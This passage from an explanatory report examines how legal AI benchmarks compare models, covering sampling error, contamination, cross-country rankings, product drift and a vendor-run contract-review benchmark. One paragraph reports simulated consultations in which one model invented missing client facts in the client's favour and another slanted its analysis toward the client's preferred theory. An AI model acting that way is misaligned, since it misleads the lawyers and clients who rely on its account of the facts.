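Arbel and Hoffman argue that courts could treat such predictions as evidence of what the parties agreed. Unusual clauses are a problem for this proposal, because parties who wanted an unusual term have the most to lose if a model fills the gap with the ordinary one.

### XLaw-JP-27B: a model for Japanese law

Anyone with the hardware can train an open-weight model further. Thomson Reuters built its own legal model this way, and its *thomson technical report* argues that many institutions could match the best models' performance by doing the same. Shin's XLaw-JP-27B, a smaller example with fuller results, is based on Qwen3.8-27B and runs on a single 48 GB GPU.

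Shin made three main changes:

1. A search system supplies passages from 8,141 Japanese laws and about 31,000 case summaries.
2. The model received extra training on 150 of its own correct answers to old bar exam questions, along with 91 contract reviews.
3. The model answers each exam question four times, and the most common answer counts.

The table shows how these changes affected scores on the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, which is worth 175 points.

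| System | 2024 exam | 2026 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one run | 79 | 88 |
| With the search system, average of four runs | 111.8 | 108.3 |
| With extra training as well, average of four runs | 115.0 | 115.8 |
| With voting as well | 129 | 130 |
| Pass mark | 93 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 173 | 171 |

XLaw-JP-27B also passed the 2025 exam, with 120 points. None of the three other open-weight models that Shin tested passed in all three years. Successful human candidates averaged 126.2 on the 2026 exam.

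Search contributed the most, and the extra training added only three to eight points. More training was sometimes harmful. When Shin trained the model on 15,000 synthetic examples with short answers, its exam answers became much shorter too, and its score on the 2026 exam fell from 105 to 70.

Specialisation did not help with contract review. Shin gave the models clauses from government model contracts and checked how many of the official commentary's points they raised. XLaw-JP-27B covered 24.0%, the same as the original Qwen model, while Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5%. Claude also graded the answers and may have favoured its own, but that cannot explain why XLaw-JP-27B did no better than Qwen.

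One example concerned a trademark licence. According to the official commentary, anyone can ask for the registration to be cancelled if the licensee misuses the mark. Claude's answer included this risk, while XLaw-JP-27B's listed missing royalties and an unclear term as problems, which would be reasonable comments on almost any licence.

It also failed the patent attorney exam, with 62 correct answers out of 120 when it needed 78. In a test on the Civil Code, it misjudged about one statement in five even when given the right article, so better search alone would not correct those mistakes.

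*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that law-specialised models built on outdated general-purpose models scored below recent models with no legal specialisation. A firm that trains its own legal model may therefore have to repeat the training whenever a better general-purpose model appears.

### What else differs between the two groups

If open-weight models score lower as a group, the cause must be some other property of those models or the way researchers run them, because publishing a model's parameters does not change its answers.

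Size is the most obvious difference. ContractEval compared open-weight models of at most 14 billion parameters with leading commercial systems, so its results are weak evidence about Kimi K3, which is 200 times larger. Researchers cannot fully correct for size, because most developers of closed models keep it secret. *GPBam* covers 25 open-weight models with 3 to 685 billion parameters and seven closed models of unknown size.

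Differences in release date can also distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models. In *Contract Interpretation and Artificial Intelligence*, Arietti and Smítal (2025) asked six models about a disputed clause under Czech law and scored their answers out of 36. The open-weight Llama 3 got 7 points, while the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31. But Llama 3 was about a year older, could not write in Czech for the final question and lacked Gemini's built-in web search. Claude Sonnet 4, which is also closed, got only 10 points, so closed weights evidently do not explain Gemini's higher score.

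How much a model reasons can affect its score more than whether its weights are open. In Vals AI's LegalBench table, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 scored 66.0% without reasoning and 76.1% with it. That difference is four times the gap between Kimi K3 and the leader. But more reasoning is not always better. In Shin's tests, another open-weight model, Qwen3-Swallow 32B, left 12% of exam questions unanswered, typically because it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit.

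In the Thai test, 27 of the 33 models improved when they could search the statutes, but six got worse. A ranking of models with search therefore partly measures how well each one uses the search tool.

Numerical precision mainly affects open-weight models in these studies, because researchers often compress them to fit their hardware. ContractEval shows that compression can greatly reduce performance when the model also uses reasoning. Renting an open-weight model does not guarantee full precision, because hosts may compress it too. Vaddi also warns that a host's settings may differ from those of a local copy.

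Finally, a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. Shin developed the prompts and search system around XLaw-JP-27B and acknowledges that they may not suit competing models. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, the Qwen-3.5 models gave unusable answers to between 12% and 69% of questions when they used reasoning without a fixed answer format, and to almost none when they used the format without reasoning. Qwen-3.6 35B, by contrast, did best with reasoning and no fixed format.

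Researchers could reduce these problems by running each pair of models twice. In the first run, both would get the same prompt, sources and length limit. In the second, each would use the settings that worked best for it on a separate set of practice questions. If the closed model scored higher both times, a firm could be more confident that the model itself was better. The firm would still have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth sending its clients' contracts to someone else's server.

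## What a score difference between two models can prove

It is tempting to read a leaderboard this way: model X scored higher than model Y, so X is more reliable for legal work. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The difference is too large to be due to chance.
2. The models had not seen the questions before.
3. The questions represent the work.
4. The system that researchers tested is the one lawyers will use.
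5. The tester is impartial.

If one of them fails, X may still be the better model, but the scores don't prove it.

### Chance

Suppose a model answers 48 of 60 contract questions correctly, or 80%. A different set of 60 questions would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all those the tester could have asked. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample:

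standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 60 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or 5.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, about 10 points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

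The formula gives too small a margin of error for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets a perfect score, the margin falls to zero. In the Indian study by John and colleagues, ChatGPT got all ten cases on offer and acceptance right, so the formula would put its true accuracy at exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, runs from 72% to 100%.

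A comparison of two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If each scores about 80% on its own set of 60 questions, the margin for the difference is about 14 points. If both answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. This usually gives a smaller margin, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller gives the formula:

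standard error of the difference = √(SE_X² + SE_Y² − 2 × SE_X × SE_Y × r)

SE_X and SE_Y are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. If r is 0.5, the margin in this example falls from 14 points to 10.

The usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss. In the Indian study, ChatGPT got 53 of 60 cases right and Perplexity got 46. If Perplexity missed the same seven cases as ChatGPT plus seven more, the split is 7 to 0, and a fair coin would give a result that lopsided 1.6% of the time. If the two systems never missed the same case, the split is 14 to 7, and a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided 19% of the time. The same totals can be fairly strong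 or weak evidence, depending on which cases each system missed.

Several questions about one document also provide less information than the same number about separate documents. ContractNLI's 2,091 test questions concern only 123 contracts, and a model that misreads a contract may get several questions about it wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Zhang and colleagues treated each contract as a unit. On 30 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 was consistently right on one more statement than Jev, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 10 points in Jev's favour to 17 in Claude's.

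These margins don't include disagreement between graders or show whether a difference matters in practice. On 10,000 questions, a two-point gap would be well beyond chance, but a law firm might never notice it.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. This is a problem when the model remembers that the answer to the question about Ana and Ben is "contract". Remembering the law is fine, since a lawyer should also know that a revocation takes effect on arrival.

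In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in SARA, a public dataset of American tax problems. They asked each model to pick a problem's original wording from among reworded versions. To prevent lucky guesses, they put the original in an answer position that the model had tended to choose less often in earlier tests. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect recognition, GPT-4o scored between 24% and 29%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored over 90%.

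A high score does not prove contamination, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rewordings and a strong model might notice which version a person wrote. The developers of closed models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check it directly. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites research in which indirect signals of contamination were weak and sensitive to small changes in wording.

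Rewriting the problems is a better test. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the cases, in the tax rules or in both, and used a program to work out the new answers. In one set of problems, the model had to judge whether a statement about someone's tax was true, and in the other it had to calculate the exact amount.

| Task and model | Original | New case | New rules | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
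| Judging statements, GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Judging statements, GPT-4.1 | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| Calculating tax, GPT-5 | 80% | 76% | 77% | 74% |
| Calculating tax, GPT-4.1 | 42% | 38% | 49% | 32% |

The researchers conclude that contamination substantially inflates reported scores. The results on the statements support this, since GPT-5 went from leading GPT-4.1 by 18 points to trailing it by 11. On the calculations, however, GPT-5's lead grew from 38 points to 42, so memorised answers can't explain that lead. GPT-4.1 rarely calculated the right amount, so its steady score on the statements may be due more to how the researchers built them than to sound reasoning.

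For legal problems without numbers, a useful rewrite has to change the answer. A memorised answer of "contract" would still be correct if Ana and Ben were renamed, but wrong if Ben's acceptance were moved to 8 March. But a lawyer has to work out the new answer, since no program can calculate it.

Researchers can also use cases that courts decided after a model's training ended. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), a test built from court decisions in five European countries, compared models' accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards with their accuracy on those up to 2023. All nine models were slightly less accurate on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Llama 3.3, whose training data ends in December 2023, lost 2.4 points, but some models that could have seen both groups lost at least as much, so there was little sign that memory had helped. This kind of comparison is not conclusive, because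 new cases may be harder than old ones, and they too can enter training data once someone publishes the test.

### Exam facts and clients' facts

An exam problem gives the date on which Ben posted his letter. In practice, Ben might say 6 March while Ana points to a postmark of 8 March, and the case would depend on whom a court believed. Shi and colleagues note that real clients also sometimes hide unfavourable facts.

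In an experiment reported in *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students without legal training read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the claimant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. People may remember their own disputes better than a stranger's, but they also have more reason to leave things out.

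*DLawBench* (2026) tests models on whole consultations. When a simulated client gave short, reluctant answers, Kimi K2.6 filled in the missing facts in the client's favour. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions and reported the answers faithfully, but based its analysis on the legal theory the client preferred. A good memo would have listed confirmed facts, the client's denials and open questions separately. Neither mistake could occur in an exam that states all the facts and asks a neutral question.

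Researchers can measure whether exam scores predict performance on real cases. *LegalScope* (2026) tests the same models on both, and lists LEXam among the earlier benchmarks that did not. The problem extends beyond law. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether the test measured what it was supposed to.

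### Rankings across countries

Even if a test represents legal work in one country, its ranking of models may not hold in another. Ovcharov gave nine models the same kinds of task on French, Dutch, Polish, Czech and Lithuanian court decisions, in the original languages. The models had to name the type of court, the form of the decision, its subject area or, for France only, the outcome.

Twelve combinations of country and task allowed a meaningful comparison. Ovcharov counted a model as the leader only if it beat each of the other eight in a paired test. Nine models make 36 pairs, so about two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equally good. The test corrected for this. Only two combinations had a leader. Qwen3 235B led on the form of French decisions, and Mistral Large 3 led on the type of Lithuanian court.

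But half of the twelve combinations had a serious flaw. The answer often appeared in the text, which hid real differences between the models. French Supreme Court decisions, for example, begin with the court's name, and a simple keyword search identified the form of 96% of the Dutch decisions. When Ovcharov hid the telltale words, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on that task, close to the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Claude Sonnet 5's score barely changed. With the words hidden, it came first in five of the six flawed combinations and was the clear leader in two, replacing both Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large 3.

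The other six combinations are better evidence on whether rankings hold.

| Task | Most accurate model | Second | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch court type | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3 32B | 0.4 |
| Polish court type | Llama 4 Maverick | Nemotron Super 3 | 0.4 |
| French outcome | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3 235B | 3.2 |
| French subject area | Nemotron Super 3 | Nova Pro | 1.5 |
| Dutch subject area | Qwen3 32B | Nemotron Super 3 | 1.8 |
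| Lithuanian subject area | Mistral Large 3 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5 |

Five different models came first, and chance could explain every one of these gaps. But across the twelve combinations, more than half of the pairs of models differed significantly. A test like this can distinguish a good model from a weak one, but a firm can't count on the winner in one country to win in another.

The cause of the changes is unclear because the countries differ in more than language and law. Most of the decisions in the French outcome task come from France's highest court, while other tasks include many from lower courts. Yang and colleagues' CROSSLEX avoids this problem by using the same facts under each legal system. *Multi-Legal-Bench* also covers only civil-law countries and includes no GPT or Gemini models, and classifying decisions requires much less reasoning than advising Ben.

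In an earlier version of the study, the scoring program rejected answers with Czech accents, which most of the models had used. That version therefore reported that Nemotron Super 3 was far ahead on the form of Czech decisions, by a margin that chance would almost never produce. Statistical tests cannot detect this kind of error, but reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would probably reveal it.

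### Versions and products

Researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection that lets a program send prompts directly to the model. Most people use a website or an app, which adds hidden instructions and often web search. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by sending the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions came from nine general benchmarks, none of them legal.

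Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average in the chat products than through the API. Model rankings in the two settings agreed only partly, with an average correlation of 0.52. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% in the app. Rankings were most stable on tests where the models' scores were far apart.

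Wang and colleagues then added leaked or published copies of the hidden instructions to the API prompts, but this hardly reduced the accuracy gap. They could not confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model. They had also switched off web search, or told the model not to use it, so the difference in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

The model behind a name can also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers and found that all offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that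 the model in service was the one in the provider's safety reports.

An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB2*, ran the same model on 128 office tasks through two hosting companies, and it scored 26.1 with the first and 62.3 with the second. The first host rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed 13, and the second cut off long answers. *IB2* therefore defines the thing being tested as the whole system, which includes the model, host, numerical precision, reasoning setting, tools and testing software.

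A firm can deal with much of this by testing the product it plans to buy, with the settings its lawyers will use. It could also keep a few dozen of its own questions and repeat them after each update. A set that small would reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a drop of three points.

### LegalOn's contract-review benchmark

Vendors have a reason to publish tests that their products win. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compared the company's product with general-purpose models on 21 guidelines, such as whether a clinical trial agreement gives the sponsor at least 30 days to review a manuscript. In 3,282 head-to-head reviews, the product ranked first on all 21 guidelines.

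LegalOn had a language model judge the reviews without telling it which system had written each one. The model compared each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same review both times. Lawyers checked a sample of its decisions. LegalOn also used each competitor's strongest model and published confidence intervals, and its own interval did not overlap with any competitor's. Chance and a preference for the first answer are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

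The main problem is that the systems did not do the same task. The general-purpose models received the whole contract and all the guidelines at once, while LegalOn's product ran about 21 separate checks. That product is built on general-purpose models, so the benchmark mostly compares two ways of using them. In *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*, a sponsored article, LegalOn's chief executive Lewis (2026) acknowledges this and argues that the software around a model matters a great deal. That may well be right, but a firm could also give Claude the guidelines one at a time, and the benchmark would need to include that option to show how much LegalOn's own work adds.

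LegalOn defends using a single pass on the grounds that most in-house teams work that way. If they do, the comparison is useful to a team choosing between the product and its current habits. The comparison does not support the broader claim that general-purpose models cannot match the product's accuracy.

LegalOn reports a lead of 87 Elo points over the next system. Elo is a rating system from chess that works much like the Bradley-Terry model, and a lead of 87 points means winning about 62% of comparisons. This win rate doesn't show how often either system is correct. Lawyers could have measured accuracy by preparing an answer key and counting each system's mistakes, since each guideline is either met or not.

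All the listed contributors work for LegalOn, and an outside lawyer might have caught an error in LegalOn's first example. The guideline requires that a tenant be free to transfer a lease without consent, but LegalOn warns that a wrong answer could give the tenant that freedom.

Selective publication is harder to detect than an unequal task. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If a company tries 27 versions on a 60-question test and each has a true accuracy of 80%, the best will typically score about 90% by luck. A margin of error calculated for that score alone would not reveal the selection.

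Independent companies can have conflicts of interest too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company selling both training data and evaluations has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. Keeping the questions secret protects a test from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. An independent auditor could inspect them without publishing them.

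A commercial interest does not make a result wrong. Ovcharov works for the legal technology company LawRider, but released the data and every model's answers, and listed the findings that the scoring error invalidated. Lewis also concedes that no benchmark can replace a buyer's tests on its own contracts.

### What a sound comparison should report

A reader can check most of the five premises if the researchers publish the following:

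- the number of questions, the number of separate contracts or cases behind them, and the margin of error for each score
- the paired difference between the models with its margin, and how many models the researchers compared
- the score of a method that needs no legal knowledge, such as a keyword search
- when the questions became public, when each model's training ended if known, and the results on new or rewritten questions
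- separate results for each country, language and type of task
- who wrote the answer key, and how often the graders agreed
- the exact version of each model, the dates of the test, the host or product, and the settings for search and reasoning
- how many answers failed or were unusable, and whether these counted as wrong
- who paid for the test, what they sell, and which results they left out
- every answer, unless confidentiality prevents it.

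The conclusion should be no broader than the test. For example, researchers might report that model X's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than model Y's, with a 95% margin of error of 7 points, on 200 new questions about contract formation under English law, asked through a law firm's subscription in November. A firm that advises on English contracts could act on that result, while one that drafts leases in Poland would need to run its own test.
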